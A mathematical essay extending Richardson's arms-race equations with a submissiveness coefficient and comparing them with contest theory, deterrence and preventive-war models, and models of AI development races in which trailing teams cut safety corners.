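Grievances can break this cycle. If both countries have the same grievance g, the leader's arms decay towards g/α instead of zero. With these coefficients, a g of about 0.24 units a year or more keeps the leader strong enough to make the other side submit permanently, even though the same grievance pushes that side to arm. Lasting submission therefore requires the leader to keep arming against a country with no weapons, because without a grievance its arms decay and it loses its advantage.

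Under Richardson's older definition of x, threats minus cooperation, the race ends very differently. Once the trailing side passes through zero and begins to cooperate, the leader's reaction kx[1 + σd] becomes negative, so the leader disarms too, and the bracketed factor speeds this up. In the 51-to-49 race, the leader reaches zero less than four months after its rival. After that, both sides cooperate more and more closely, the gap between them closes, and the arms race does not resume.

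This attractive result depends entirely on the definition, because the same coefficients produce a permanent reconciliation if fear can turn into trade and a recurring race if fear can only empty the arsenals. Richardson's wording in the 1951 letter fits the second version better, in which arms levels stop at zero. A frightened country may well start trading with its rival, but the first version requires the amount of trade to match exactly how far the country's arms level falls below zero, and it cannot distinguish willing cooperation from tribute.

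### When the rivals differ

No two countries have identical coefficients, so perfect parity is mainly useful as a reference point. At a moment when both sides hold the same amount a, the second side gains on the first at the rate

[(l − k) + (α − β)]a + (h − g)

A higher defence coefficient, a lower fatigue coefficient or a greater grievance moves a side ahead. The effects of the first two grow with the arsenals, while the effect of a greater grievance stays constant. The submissiveness coefficients have no effect while the sides are equal.

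A difference in grievance alone is the easiest to follow, because it simply adds h − g to the gap equation. Below the threshold, the gap now moves towards (h − g)/(k + α − kσs) rather than zero. This value is small when the total is small and grows as the total approaches the threshold. With the coefficients of the runaway case and a difference of 0.02 units a year, the more aggrieved side would have a lead of about 0.02 units at a total of 0.2 and about 0.18 units at a total of 1.1.

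Above the threshold, a country with a stronger lasting motive to arm can still lose the race by starting late. At a total of 2, the more contented side keeps and extends any lead of more than about 0.03 units. At a total of 0.2, the same lead would disappear, and the other side would move ahead.

Differences in submissiveness work less directly than one would expect. If only σ and ρ differ, the gap equation becomes

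dd/dt = d[k × (σ + ρ)/2 × s − (k + α)] + k(σ − ρ)d²/2

Near parity d² is tiny, so the first term dominates, and it contains only the average of the two coefficients. A very submissive country and a barely submissive one therefore tip at the same total as two countries that are both moderately submissive. The last term favours the less submissive side, whichever is ahead, but it matters only once the gap is large. A submissive country with a cheaper arms industry may therefore take the lead before its submissiveness has much effect, and the less submissive country, now the weaker side, then has to decide how long to hold out.

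The more submissive side need not be the poorer one, because wealth enters mainly through the fatigue coefficient, which is separate from σ. Suppose a rich country has a fatigue coefficient of 0.1 and stops reacting at a gap of half a unit (σ = 2). A poorer one has a fatigue coefficient of 0.4 and keeps reacting up to a gap of two units (σ = 0.5). Both have k = 0.9 and no grievance. If the poor country is ahead by 1.6 units to 1, the rich one cuts its arms by 0.39 units a year, although it could afford to catch up. If the rich country is ahead by the same amount, the poor one adds 0.61 units a year. A forecast based only on wealth would get both cases wrong, as would one that inferred each country's submissiveness from its budget.

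### The path to submission

In the equations, a runaway race can end with one side submitting and disarming. But the equations don't include fighting, so they can't show whether that side would disarm without a war.

The path to dominance is also dangerous. In the race that began at 51 to 49, combined arms rise to more than six times their starting level before falling. During the last five months, the leader's arms grow by almost half while its rival's disappear. The trailing government would see its chances worsen by the week. This is the usual setting for a preventive attack, which a state makes because it expects to be weaker later.

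War or bankruptcy would end a race early. Suppose, for illustration, that war breaks out whenever combined arms reach 5 units. The race that starts at 60 to 40 peaks at 4.0 units and ends in submission. The races that start at 51 to 49 and 50.1 to 49.9 both reach 5 units while the trailing side is still building, so they end in war. On that assumption, submission is the likelier ending for rivals who start out unequal. Near-equals would also reach submission if the race continued, but they would probably fight first.

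## Other ways to write submission into the equations

Richardson's bracket is about the simplest formula that does what he wanted, but two of its features are hard to defend. It speeds up the leader as well as slowing the trailing side, and it measures the lead in absolute amounts of arms. Changing each feature in turn shows which results come from the idea of submission and which come from the way he wrote it. Both calculations were done for this report and, like the earlier ones, assume that the two sides have identical coefficients.

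### When the gap affects only the trailing side

Let y be the leader, and let it react to its rival as in the linear model:

dx/dt = ky[1 − σ(y − x)] − αx + g

dy/dt = kx − αy + g

Subtracting the first line from the second gives the equation for the gap d:

dd/dt = d[kσy − (k + α)]

Here y replaces the total s in Richardson's version. The gap therefore widens when the leader's arms alone, rather than the two sides' combined arms, exceed (k + α)/(kσ). Near parity the leader holds half the total, so the total at which parity becomes unstable doubles to 2(k + α)/(kσ). The leader's acceleration therefore accounted for half of the original instability.

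With the earlier made-up coefficients (k = 1, α = 0.27, σ = 0.02), the threshold near parity rises from 63.5 units to 127. The size of the lead now matters too. Two sides with about 40 units each converge, but two sides with 70 and 10 already drift apart, although the total is 80 in both cases.

The runaway race that starts at 51 to 49 still ends with the trailing side at zero, but it takes about 4.1 years instead of 3.0, and combined arms peak at about 12 units instead of 6.6. Reaching submission is therefore more dangerous, since near-equals build up almost twice as many arms before one gives way.

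### When the lead is a ratio

The other change replaces the gap with the relative gap, r = d/s, which is 0 at parity and 1 when the trailing side has nothing. With no grievances and both sides affected again, the equations are

dx/dt = ky(1 − σr) − αx

dy/dt = kx(1 + σr) − αy

Here σ is a pure number, so its values are not comparable with the earlier 0.02. The gap now grows at a proportional rate of kσ − k − α, and the total at k − α − kσr². The relative gap widens when the gap grows proportionally faster than the total, so the difference between these rates gives

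dr/dt = kr[σ(1 + r²) − 2]

The relative gap widens when σ(1 + r²) exceeds 2 and narrows when it is less than 2. Fatigue does not affect this condition because it removes the same fraction of both arsenals. The overall level of arms does not affect it either, so rivals with 1 and 3 units behave like rivals with 1,000 and 3,000.

At σ = 1.6 the dividing line is r = 0.5, a ratio of three to one. With x = 1 and y = 3, the trailing side's reaction is 3k × 0.2 = 0.6k and the leader's is k × 1.8 = 1.8k. The leader adds three times as much and loses three times as much to fatigue, so the ratio does not change. At two to one, the trailing side grows proportionally faster and catches up. At four to one, the leader pulls away, and with k at 0.9 a year the trailing side has no arms left after about 15 months.

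| σ | Ratio beyond which the leader pulls away | Ratio at which the trailing side stops reacting |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 9.9 to 1 | 11 to 1 |
| 1.4 | 4.8 to 1 | 6 to 1 |
| 1.6 | 3 to 1 | 4.3 to 1 |
| 1.8 | 2 to 1 | 3.5 to 1 |

Below σ = 1 neither side submits, because r never exceeds 1 and the trailing side's bracket stays positive. Above σ = 2 parity is unstable, and any lead grows whatever the level of arms. Between these values, the starting ratio determines whether the race returns to parity or one side comes to dominate. A race that begins at 51:49 returns to parity while both arsenals keep growing, so this version loses Richardson's result that an equal race tips into dominance once arms are high enough. If the submissiveness term applies only to the trailing side here too, the starting ratio that separates the two outcomes at σ = 1.6 rises from 3:1 to about 3.8:1, and parity becomes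 unstable only above σ = 4.

The choice matters most when capabilities grow exponentially. Suppose two rivals double their arms every year, starting with 55 and 50 units, and the trailing side stops responding when the gap reaches 50. After about 3.3 years they have 550 and 500 units, so on Richardson's formula the trailing side stops responding, even though its rival is still only 10% ahead. At the start, a gap of 50 would have meant a rival twice as strong. A fixed ratio keeps its meaning as both sides grow, which is also why it suits AI computing power. It also corresponds to a fixed delay if growth is steady. For rivals that double yearly, a side outmatched three to one is about 19 months behind.

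Ratios have some precedent. Intriligator (1964), in *Some simple models of arms races*, presented a "ratio goal" model alongside Richardson's, with reaction curves that give each side's best stock of weapons for any stock its opponent holds. Britain's two-power naval standard was a goal of this type. Hamblin, Hout and colleagues (1977), in *Arms Races*, tested Richardson's linear model against a curved one whose premises came from laboratory experiments on perception. Such experiments often find that people notice proportional differences, so 10 against 20 looks like a bigger difference than 110 against 120. The ratio goal and curved models make it less arbitrary to write the lead as a proportion, though neither is a theory of submission.

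In the ratio version, a side with no arms faces a relative gap of 1 however small its rival's arsenal is, so with σ above 1 and no grievance it never rearms. This strange result removes the earlier model's cycle of submission and rearmament, but it is not a good reason for the cycle to disappear. The budgets of 1909–13 do not favour any of the three versions either. In 1913 both the gap and the relative gap shrank after widening, while the race was still growing, which none of the versions allows when the sides are identical.

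### Sudden changes of course

Both variants keep Richardson's assumption that any lead, however small, discourages the weaker side. A government might instead respond in full to its rival until its position looks hopeless, then stop responding. If the two sides have identical coefficients and no grievances, any lead below that breaking point shrinks toward zero, as in the linear model, so arming alone never brings a side to the breaking point. The weaker side gives way only if it starts beyond that point or if a shock, such as the loss of an ally, puts it there.

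So near-equal rivals tip only if the response weakens gradually from parity onwards. The effect of a large head start depends less on the form of the response. If the breaking point is set as a ratio, a side that starts beyond it falls further behind, as in the smooth version with σ between 1 and 2.

In 1978 Wallace and Wilson examined discontinuous reactions in arms races. Such a reaction isn't necessarily submission, because spending can jump up or down. For example, a cabinet that has ignored a neighbour's build-up for years may suddenly double its own budget. A discontinuity represents submission only if spending drops and a large gap between the two sides triggers the drop.

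### Running out of resources

Caspary's 1967 alternative to Richardson's model concerns the resources available for arms. Richardson's fatigue term sets no upper limit on arms, so a country facing a strong enough rival will build up to any level. Rattinger (1976), in *Econometrics and Arms Races*, reported that reviewers agreed that Caspary's model was the most elaborate treatment of how economic burdens hold back an arms race.

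A much cruder formula than Caspary's shows the effect of a ceiling. It multiplies the reaction ky by (1 − x/M), where M is the most a country can sustain. With M at 20 units, k at 1, α at 0.27 and no grievance, the country settles at about 13 units against a rival with 10, at 18.9 against 90 and at 19.4 against 180. Its arms level off as the rival grows stronger, but a stronger rival never makes them fall. If an ally raised the ceiling, the country would start building again at once. The weaker side stops matching its rival because it has nothing left to spend, and an observer who saw only the flat budget could easily mistake that for submission.

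*Nonlinear economic growth dynamics in the context of a military arms race* (Metz and Viorel, 2020) models the economic cost of the rivalry. It treats security as a fixed total that the two countries share, and each country's military spending rises with its own insecurity. That spending comes out of the capital on which its economy grows. If both countries have equal technology, an economy that starts with a quarter of its rival's capital eventually catches up. In the paper's other example, one side's technology is 20% better, and the stronger economy ends up with about 2.2 times the capital of the weaker. Without the rivalry, the same equations give a ratio of about 1.3.

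The weaker country in this example never gives way. At the equilibrium the two countries spend the same amount on arms, as the security equations require, though one has less than half the other's capital. Matching its rival reduces the weaker country's growth. Metz and Viorel were thinking of the common explanation of the Eastern Bloc's collapse, that military competition with a richer and faster-growing opponent ruined its economy. The model supports the logic of that explanation but doesn't test it, because they chose realistic parameter values rather than fitting them to Soviet data. The model also doesn't let a government decide to stop because of the cost.

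### Having enough to deter

A weaker nuclear power may have a better reason to stop matching its rival if it already has enough weapons. In *Can Arms Races Lead to the Outbreak of War?*, Intriligator and Brito (1984) analysed a missile war between two nuclear nations to find which combinations of arsenals would lead to an attack. They found that both arms races and disarmament can lead to either peace or war, depending on where the two sides start and finish.

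A simplified deterrence condition shows how this can happen. Suppose each missile in a surprise attack destroys half a missile on the other side, and 100 surviving missiles are enough to make retaliation unacceptable. A country facing y missiles then needs

x ≥ 0.5y + 100

A side needs 300 to deter a rival with 400, and 600 to deter a rival with 1,000. If both sides have 250, each has more than the 225 it needs, so neither can safely attack. If both cut to 150, each has less than the 175 it needs, so neither deters the other any longer. Equal disarmament has therefore put both sides in danger, and equal rearmament would make them safe again.

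The condition combines a fixed number, 100 missiles, with a proportion. The fixed number matters more when arsenals are small and the proportion matters more when they are large, so a ratio rule would mislead for small arsenals and a rule based on a fixed gap would mislead for large ones. Technology changes the proportion. If each attacking missile could destroy more than one missile on the other side, the two countries could never both meet their conditions, however many they built. Intriligator and Brito similarly found that a race in the quality of weapons can make a crisis less stable.

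The weaker side in a model of this kind does not give way to a large lead. If it meets the condition, it can let its rival build and still refuse every demand. If it falls short, it is open to attack, but that does not mean it would accept terms. Richardson's equations cannot distinguish a country that has stopped arming because it feels secure from one that has stopped because it is overawed. India and Pakistan may be an example of the difference. Smith reports that their military spending between 1962 and 1997 showed more evidence than usual of a stable action-reaction pattern, which then seemed to break down at about the time both went nuclear. Submission could not easily explain the break, since neither country gave way to the other. Nuclear deterrence could, but a single break in a statistical series has many possible causes.

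Results of this kind depend heavily on what makes a government attack. Mayer (1986), in *Arms Races and War Initiation*, objected that Intriligator and Brito's conclusions rest on questionable assumptions about when a nuclear attack would begin or be deterred and the nature of nuclear war. The number of surviving missiles needed to deter an attack is, like σ, a judgment about people. In the simplified condition above, a country would be safe from attack with a far smaller arsenal if its rival regarded retaliation by even 10 surviving missiles as unacceptable.

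### When a large gap provokes

Masaki Tomochi and Mitsuo Kono, of Chuo University in Tokyo, built a model that comes closer to Richardson's term, because its reactions depend nonlinearly on the difference in arms. According to Physics World's *Chaos and the arms race* (1998), enmity raises arms in their model and deterrence slows the build-up, as submissiveness would, but a very large gap can push a state into irrational action. The article's example is Serbia, a small, isolated country that took risks that could lead to war. The article gets Richardson's first name wrong and misdates his model to the 1960s, so its paraphrase of the mathematics needs some caution.

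On this account, the weaker side may slow down without giving way, and it becomes more dangerous as its position worsens. This conflicts with Richardson's term, in which a larger gap always brings more submission. Both patterns may occur, in different countries or even in the same government at different times, and a single coefficient cannot represent that.

In Tomochi and Kono's model, slow responses made the outcome more chaotic and dangerous, and later modellers have been more interested in this kind of unpredictability than in submission. Hill (1992), in *Deterministic Quasi-Periodic Behavior of An Arms Race Model*, built three increasingly complex models, the last of them chaotic. Feichtinger, Behrens and Prskawetz (1997), in *Complex dynamics and control of arms race*, found that complicated behaviour arises only if neither nation has an absolute advantage in both its level of arms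 and its ability to keep paying for them. Even in an orderly race with a clear leader, however, the weaker side may go on arming indefinitely instead of submitting. *Stability analysis of Richardson models with delay for confrontation between two countries* (2026) combined a delay in arming with nonlinear hostility. The outcomes it describes include a "chronic arms race" that becomes a permanent background to national life, and a "powder keg".

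### What became of σ

Richardson's own coefficient rarely appears in this literature, but parity can also break down without it. *Asymmetric Outcomes in Two-Actor Conflict Dynamics* (2025) proves that a model of two interacting actors has no self-sustaining cycles but does have a pitchfork bifurcation, in which one equilibrium splits into three as a parameter changes. The restrained rivalry under Richardson's term splits in the same way when σ passes 0.667 and two unequal balances appear beside the equal one. The resemblance is mathematical and is not evidence about σ.

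In a rare later reference to the term itself, Rattinger remarks that the "submissiveness model poses no unusual obstacles to estimation". The equation is nonlinear in arms, but multiplying out the bracket makes it linear in its coefficients, so a statistician can run an ordinary regression with y, y², xy and x as separate variables. Dividing the coefficient on xy, kσ, by the coefficient on y, k, gives σ. The regression also provides a test of Richardson's formula, because the coefficients on y² and xy should be equal in size and opposite in sign. Caspary's model is harder to estimate because no such rearrangement makes it linear.

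The main obstacle is the shortage of data. Rattinger warned that with six observations and four explanatory variables, a fit has to explain more than 99% of the variation to be statistically significant. The submissiveness equation has four explanatory variables, and Richardson's pre-war budgets provide only four yearly increases. The variables also tend to rise together during a race, which makes their effects hard to separate. This problem had already left many coefficients uncertain in Lambelet's study of the Middle East, even though its equations fit the data very well. When the two sides stay nearly level, xy and y² are almost identical and nearly cancel out, so almost any value of σ would fit the data. Estimating σ would require a long rivalry in which the lead changed a great deal while the two countries' other motives stayed roughly constant.

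## Quitting, continuing or gambling: the trailing side's choice

A rational government will keep competing only if catching up is worth the cost. Economists study such decisions as contests, in which each competitor chooses how much to spend and the spending determines its chance of winning. Arms races are most like the all-pay contest, where the side that spends more wins and the loser can't recover what it spent, for example on battleships.

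### A contest with a head start

Suppose two competitors each value a prize at 100, and the leader has a head start of 60 before either side spends anything. Each unit of spending adds one unit to a competitor's total. The trailing side must spend more than 60 to beat even a leader that spends nothing, and it won't spend more than the prize is worth. The leader can therefore guarantee a win by spending 40, which raises its total to 100 and leaves it a profit of 60.

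Neither side can settle on a fixed sum. If the trailing side always spent 70, the leader would spend slightly more than 10 and win, so the trailing side would do better to stay out. If it always stayed out, the leader would spend nothing, and the trailing side could then win by spending 61. In equilibrium, both sides therefore randomize. The trailing side stays out with probability 0.6 and otherwise spends between 60 and 100, with every amount equally likely. The leader spends nothing with probability 0.6 and otherwise spends between 0 and 40.

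Neither side can improve on this. If the leader spends b, it wins with probability 0.6 + b/100, so its expected profit is 60 + b − b = 60, whatever it spends. If the trailing side spends s, it wins with probability s/100, so its expected profit is zero, the same as if it stayed out. The same reasoning gives the results for other head starts.

| Head start | Chance that the trailing side stays out | Trailing side's average spending | Leader's average spending | Trailing side's average when it competes |
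|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 20 | 20% | 48 | 32 | 60 |
| 40 | 40% | 42 | 18 | 70 |
| 60 | 60% | 32 | 8 | 80 |
| 80 | 80% | 18 | 2 | 90 |
| 100 | 100% | 0 | 0 | – |

At a head start of 100, the trailing side always quits, because winning would cost at least as much as the prize is worth. At smaller head starts, it outspends the leader on average because it has to make up the deficit first. When it competes, it also spends more the further behind it starts. Anyone who studied only the races in which the weaker side competed would therefore conclude that falling behind makes competitors more determined.

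The argument doesn't depend on these numbers. *All-Pay Contests* (Siegel, 2006) gives a general formula for each competitor's expected gain when competitors differ in technology, cost of capital or earlier investment, and uses it to work out who takes part. *Asymmetric Contests with Head Starts and Nonmonotonic Costs* (Siegel, 2014) applies similar methods to head starts, which can represent incumbency, past investment or better technology.

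### Richardson's bracket as a chance of competing

Richardson multiplied the trailing side's reaction by 1 − σ × gap. If σ is 0.01, this factor is 0.4 at a gap of 60 and zero at a gap of 100, the same as the probability that the trailing side competes in the all-pay contest. A calculating competitor can therefore look submissive in Richardson's sense. For such a competitor, σ is the cost of one unit of arms divided by the value of the prize, and 1/σ is the largest gap worth closing.

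On this reading, a nation's σ can change. It falls when the stakes rise, so the same country might abandon a race over a distant colony but persist in one over its independence. It also falls when arms become cheaper. If each unit cost half as much, a head start of 60 would keep the trailing side out only 30% of the time, and only a head start of 200 would make it quit for certain. In Richardson's own version, cheaper arms reduce fatigue but don't change σ. A fall in the price of weapons is therefore a way to distinguish a country that gives way by calculation from one that gives way because it is overawed.

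Richardson's model and the contest agree only on whether the trailing side competes. Richardson's leader reacts more strongly when it is ahead, whereas the leader in the contest cuts its average spending from 50 at parity to 8 with a head start of 60. Beyond the limit, the trailing side spends nothing in the contest but starts scrapping what it has in Richardson's equations. The contest also happens only once, while most real races have many stages.

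### How a small lead can end a patent race

Extra stages can make a trailing side quit much sooner. *Dynamic Contests* (Konrad, 2010) reviews races to be the first to win a given number of battles, such as the research steps toward a patent. Each battle is an all-pay contest, and the patent is worth 100.

If both firms need one more win, they spend 50 each on average, which uses up the prize, so neither expects a profit. If the leader needs one win and the follower two, the follower has no reason to spend. Winning the next battle would only bring it level with the leader, where it would expect no profit, and losing would also leave it with nothing. A one-win lead therefore ends the race. When both firms still need two wins, neither can win the patent in the next battle, but the winner of that battle will win the race, so they fight it as hard as they would a final.

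Economists call this fall in effort the discouragement effect. It is less severe when luck plays a part. In a lottery contest, a firm's chance of winning equals its share of the total spending. In a level final, each firm would spend 25 and expect a profit of 25. With the follower one step behind, the leader stands to gain 75 from the next battle, because winning brings the patent, worth 100, and losing brings a level final, worth 25. The follower stands to gain only 25. The leader spends about 14 and the follower about 5. The follower still has a one-in-eight chance of the patent, so it stays in but spends little. Konrad reports that Harris and Vickers found similar discouragement in research races in 1985, and that a later study found it in American primary elections.

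Drew Fudenberg and three other economists examined an even more extreme case in 1983. If each firm can see the other's progress and respond at once, a very small lead may be enough to win, because the leader can match any burst of effort and still finish first. The follower foresees this and drops out, and the leader can then slow down. Competition survives if the follower can overtake before the leader responds, which economists call leapfrogging. Suppose the prize is worth 100, and staying in for a year costs 10 and gives the follower a 20% chance of a breakthrough that would make the leader quit. That chance is worth 20, so the follower stays in. A 5% chance would be worth only 5, so the follower would quit.

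Hidden progress also affects whether the follower competes, but it doesn't always keep the follower in the race. Suppose a follower thinks there is a 60% chance that its rival is 100 units ahead and a 40% chance that they are level, and only the rival knows which. In the all-pay contest with a prize of 100, the follower stays out 60% of the time and otherwise spends up to 40, for an overall average of 8. If it could see the gap, it would spend nothing when it was behind and 50 on average when the two were level. Secrecy therefore leads it to enter some races it cannot win and stay out of 60% of those it could. A rival that is level gains 60 from the follower's doubt. *The Value of Information in Asymmetric All-Pay Auctions* finds that this kind of gain depends on how likely different head starts are, so keeping a lead secret does not always help the leader.

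### When the trailing side has more to lose

In these races both sides want the prize equally, but a country facing defeat may care far more about avoiding it than its rival cares about winning. Konrad describes a tug-of-war, in which each battle moves the contest one step toward victory for one side or the other. Suppose final victory is worth 50 to the winner and final defeat is worth −100 to the loser.

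When the leader is one battle away from victory, it will spend up to 50 to win that battle, but its opponent would spend up to 100 to stop it. The opponent can guarantee winning the battle by spending 50. The leader therefore gains nothing on average by getting that close, and the opponent loses 50 defending itself. Both prefer to stay near the middle, and in equilibrium they may never spend anything. The leader is discouraged from pressing its advantage because the trailing side would resist hardest when closest to defeat, which is where it would be most submissive under Richardson's term.

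Drugov and Ryvkin (2020), in *Hunting for the discouragement effect in contests*, doubt that inequality generally reduces effort, at least in one-off contests other than all-pay ones. In one common version of the lottery contest, if one side's money is three times as effective as its rival's, both spend a quarter less than they would as equals. Even at ten to one, the weaker side spends about a third of what it would at parity. In other versions, total effort rises with inequality. One of their examples resembles Richardson's bracket, because the stronger side speeds up as the weaker slows down. But in that example they assume that both sides stay in, even though the weaker side expects to lose more from competing than it gains and would do better to spend nothing.

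The evidence they cite from sport is also mixed. Several studies found that when a superstar was present, the other competitors did worse in golf and chess but better in sprinting, athletics and swimming. A runner has reasons to try hard besides first place, such as a personal best. Countries have such reasons too, since a country that loses an arms race can still use its army to guard a border. As Konrad points out, competitors who value winning single battles need not stop trying when they fall behind. Grievance plays much the same part in Richardson's equations, where it keeps a country arming past the gap of 1/σ.

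### When the leader can attack

A firm that drops out of a patent race loses only the patent, but a state that stops arming may be invaded. Fearon's model includes this danger. In each period, each of two states decides whether to add a unit of arms, sees what the other has done, and then decides whether to attack. Arms accumulate, and an attacker wins if it has at least a certain multiple of the defender's arms, say 1.5.

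Two states that begin with nothing both build until they have three units each, then stop, because a fourth unit would still leave a state short of the 4.5 it needs to beat 3. When the states are unequal, their behavior depends heavily on the exact gap. Suppose a unit costs half a state's income for the period, conquest adds 80% to the winner's income, and states value next period's income at 90% of this period's. Fearon's formulas then give the following results.

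| Leader's and trailing side's arms | Chance that the trailing side builds | Chance that the leader builds | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 and 4 | 93% | under 1% | Return to near-equality |
| 5 and 3 | 7% | 94% | Leader attacks |
| 6 and 3 | 0% | 0% | Leader attacks |

When the leader has 5 units and the trailing side has 4, the leader cannot yet win, and one more unit keeps the trailing side safe. At 5 against 3, the leader can already win, and if both sides build, it can still win at 6 against 4. An extra unit would save the trailing side only if the leader did not build, so the trailing side usually keeps its money. A one-unit difference therefore takes it from almost always building to almost never building, whereas Richardson's bracket declines gradually.

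The trailing side's budget would look like submission in either case. But in this model, the trailing side stops arming because it expects to be conquered, and stopping does nothing to prevent that. An unequal arms race can therefore slow down just before a war.

Fearon also considers a state that builds faster than its rival. If its advantage is very large, it attacks at the outset. If the advantage is moderate, both sides build for a while, until neither can be sure that the other will continue. The slower state may gamble that its rival will stop. If the rival keeps building, the slower state faces war or coercion. If the race ends peacefully, the faster state has more arms.

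In practice the trailing side could offer territory or money. Once there is an imbalance, some transfer would leave both states better off than a destructive war, so concession ought to be common. Fearon gives two reasons why it may not be. Each side may misjudge how willing the other is to fight, and the stronger side may be unable to guarantee that it won't demand more later.

### Attacking before the gap opens

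Fearon and the political scientist Robert Powell call the lack of such a guarantee a commitment problem. It can lead a state to launch a preventive attack.

Suppose two countries have 100 to share this year and 400 over the years that follow. War costs each of them 50, and the winner takes everything. The declining country has an even chance of winning today, so war now is worth 0.5 × 500 − 50, or 200. If it waits, its chance of winning falls to 20%, and a later war would be worth 0.2 × 400 − 50, or 30. Its rival would then have no reason to leave it more than 30. Even if the rival handed over all of this year's 100, waiting would be worth 130, compared with 200 for war now.

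The declining country therefore attacks, although an equal split would give each side 250. The rising country would gladly promise such a split, but it will have no reason to keep the promise once it is stronger.

The expected fall matters more here than the present gap. If the declining country's chance of winning would drop only to 40%, waiting could be worth up to 210 and the two countries could reach a bargain. A country that is already weak has little to gain from war. With a 20% chance of winning today and 5% later, fighting now is worth 50, so even a modest settlement this year would satisfy it. Preventive attack mainly tempts countries that are nearly equal to their rivals but expect to fall behind, and Richardson's runaway race puts countries in that position.

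Peace can also become too expensive for both sides. Fearon describes an earlier model of Powell's in which deterrence requires such large forces that states would rather fight a war at even odds than pay for them indefinitely. A trailing state in that position cannot afford to keep up, but it would not be safe if it stopped.

### Concession as the challenger grows stronger

*Jihad over Centuries* (Kubo and Tsuda, 2026) uses a single model of fighting and conceding to study how Islamic states in West Africa responded to European colonisers. In the model, a militarily stronger challenger starts with less territory than the state it faces. Each side can claim more territory or stay quiet, and a side that has made no claim can concede to one that has. War breaks out if both sides press claims or if one refuses to concede. Making a claim carries a burden that the other side cannot observe.

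In one simulation, the chance that the challenger makes a claim and the other side concedes rises steadily with the challenger's strength. The chance of conflict also rises at first, but it drops sharply once the challenger is much stronger, because war requires both sides to be willing to fight. As a rough illustration, suppose the challenger makes a demand half the time and the other side resists half the time. A quarter of their encounters then end in war and a quarter in concession. If the challenger grows so strong that it makes a demand 90% of the time and meets resistance only 10% of the time, war falls to 9% and concession rises to 81%.

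This supports Richardson's idea that overwhelming strength can bring about submission, though the most dangerous stage comes before one side becomes that strong. Unlike submission in his equations, concession in the model may break down even while the gap in strength remains. After a concession, a second-period war is more likely if the two sides were very unequal than if they were moderately unequal, even if the weaker side has gained no strength in between.

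Kubo and Tsuda built the model to explain a pattern they had already found. Jihadist violence today is concentrated where poorly armed states once avoided open resistance, and the two argue that the ideology survived underground there. The simulation shows that their explanation is coherent for one set of parameter values, but it is not independent evidence that the explanation is correct.

### Gambling on an unsafe technology

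A side that cannot catch up by spending more may still catch up by taking risks. This option matters most for technologies that could harm everyone, and most formal work on it concerns AI.

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) model teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with a probability equal to the winner's safety level and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures enmity.

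Suppose everyone's capability is public, the leader is ahead by 0.2 and enmity is 0.5. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.6, the trailing team could win by choosing just under 0.4. Winning would be worth about 0.4 to it, whereas letting the leader win would be worth 0.6 × 0.5, or 0.3, so it would cut its precautions and win. The leader can prevent this only by lowering its safety level to 0.4. The trailing team could then win only with a safety level below 0.2, which would be worth no more to it than losing, at 0.4 × 0.5, or 0.2.

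In general, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by the enmity, e, up to a maximum of 1. In this example the trailing team loses but still causes a 60% chance of disaster, because the leader has to cut corners to stay ahead. The danger disappears once the lead is at least as large as e. Like 1/σ, this is a threshold for giving way, but it rises with hostility. A lead of 0.5 would be safe against a rival with an enmity of 0.5, but the leader would need a lead of 1 against a rival that considers losing as bad as a disaster (e = 1).

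What teams know also affects the risk. Suppose two teams have an enmity of 1 and capabilities that are equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 2. If neither team knows any capabilities, even its own, both take full precautions. If each knows only its own, a weak team takes large risks, a strong team takes small ones, and the overall chance of disaster is 33%. If both capabilities are public, the chance is 42%, because two close rivals each know exactly how close they are. When enmity is low and precautions matter more than capability, public information can be safer than private information.

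Trager (2024), in *Uncertainty Information and Risk in International Technology Races*, points out that information can also make a race less risky, because a side that learns it is far behind may concede. A side that overestimates its rival may invest too much in capability and too little in safety. Whether a trailing side should know the size of the gap therefore depends on how large the gap is.

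In Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's public version, the team with the greatest capability always wins. In *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a trailing state can win by deploying a technology it doesn't fully understand. In each period, two states can deploy what they have or wait in the hope of learning more. A more powerful version of the technology is more likely both to win the race and to cause a disaster. A disaster lowers each side's payoff by 1, and losing the race lowers the loser's payoff by e, which is less than 1.

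Suppose, as a simplification, that the trailing state will certainly lose if it waits, but that deploying now gives it a 20% chance of winning and a 10% chance of causing a disaster. Deploying is then the better choice if e is above 0.1/(0.2 + 0.1), or one third. If its technology is so far behind that its chance of winning is only 2%, with the same risk of disaster, e must be above 0.83. A very weak state therefore gives up unless it regards losing as almost as bad as catastrophe, while a moderately weak one will gamble against any serious enemy.

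The full model gives a similar result. The trailing state holds back until it catches up if enmity is moderate or it is not very capable, so a wide gap is then safer than a close race. If the two states are bitter enemies and the trailing state's technology has a reasonable chance of working, it cuts corners on safety. If it then catches up, the shared risk falls because it can get the same performance more safely. Stafford and colleagues compare the state that cuts corners to a runner who is too far behind to win honestly but close enough to win by cheating.

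Safer technology can bring a trailing state back into the race. In one example with fairly low enmity, both sides always deploy their most powerful version if each attempt has less than about a 17% chance of causing a disaster. Between about 17% and 20%, the trailing state can hold back. Cutting the risk from 18% to 16% would therefore make each attempt safer but could lead to more attempts.

The model assumes that competing costs nothing in itself and that a state's progress doesn't depend on its rival's position, so a state never abandons its research because the race is lost. Stafford and colleagues expect that if states did quit at some point, corner-cutting would be worst just before it. Richardson's term predicts the opposite, since the trailing side's reaction shrinks to zero as the gap approaches 1/σ. A government that spends less on catching up may still be more dangerous if it has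 started to take risks instead.

### Stopping in return for something

A constant σ describes a calculating competitor reasonably well if the competitor can see the gap, the stakes and costs stay the same, and quitting loses it only the prize. The all-pay contest meets these conditions. A constant σ underestimates the trailing side's persistence when leapfrogging is possible, and it makes the aftermath of quitting look better than it is when the rival can attack. If losing would be a catastrophe, σ may be close to zero however large the gap is. A cheap gamble is a more basic problem, because it lets the trailing side compete in a way that the quantity of arms doesn't measure.

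The trailing side may also stop because the leader offers it something in return. In the contest with a head start of 60, the leader expects a profit of 60 and the trailing side expects nothing. If the trailing side dropped out, the leader would get the full 100. Any payment between 0 and 40 would therefore leave both better off. The upper limit of 40 equals what the two sides would otherwise spend in total.

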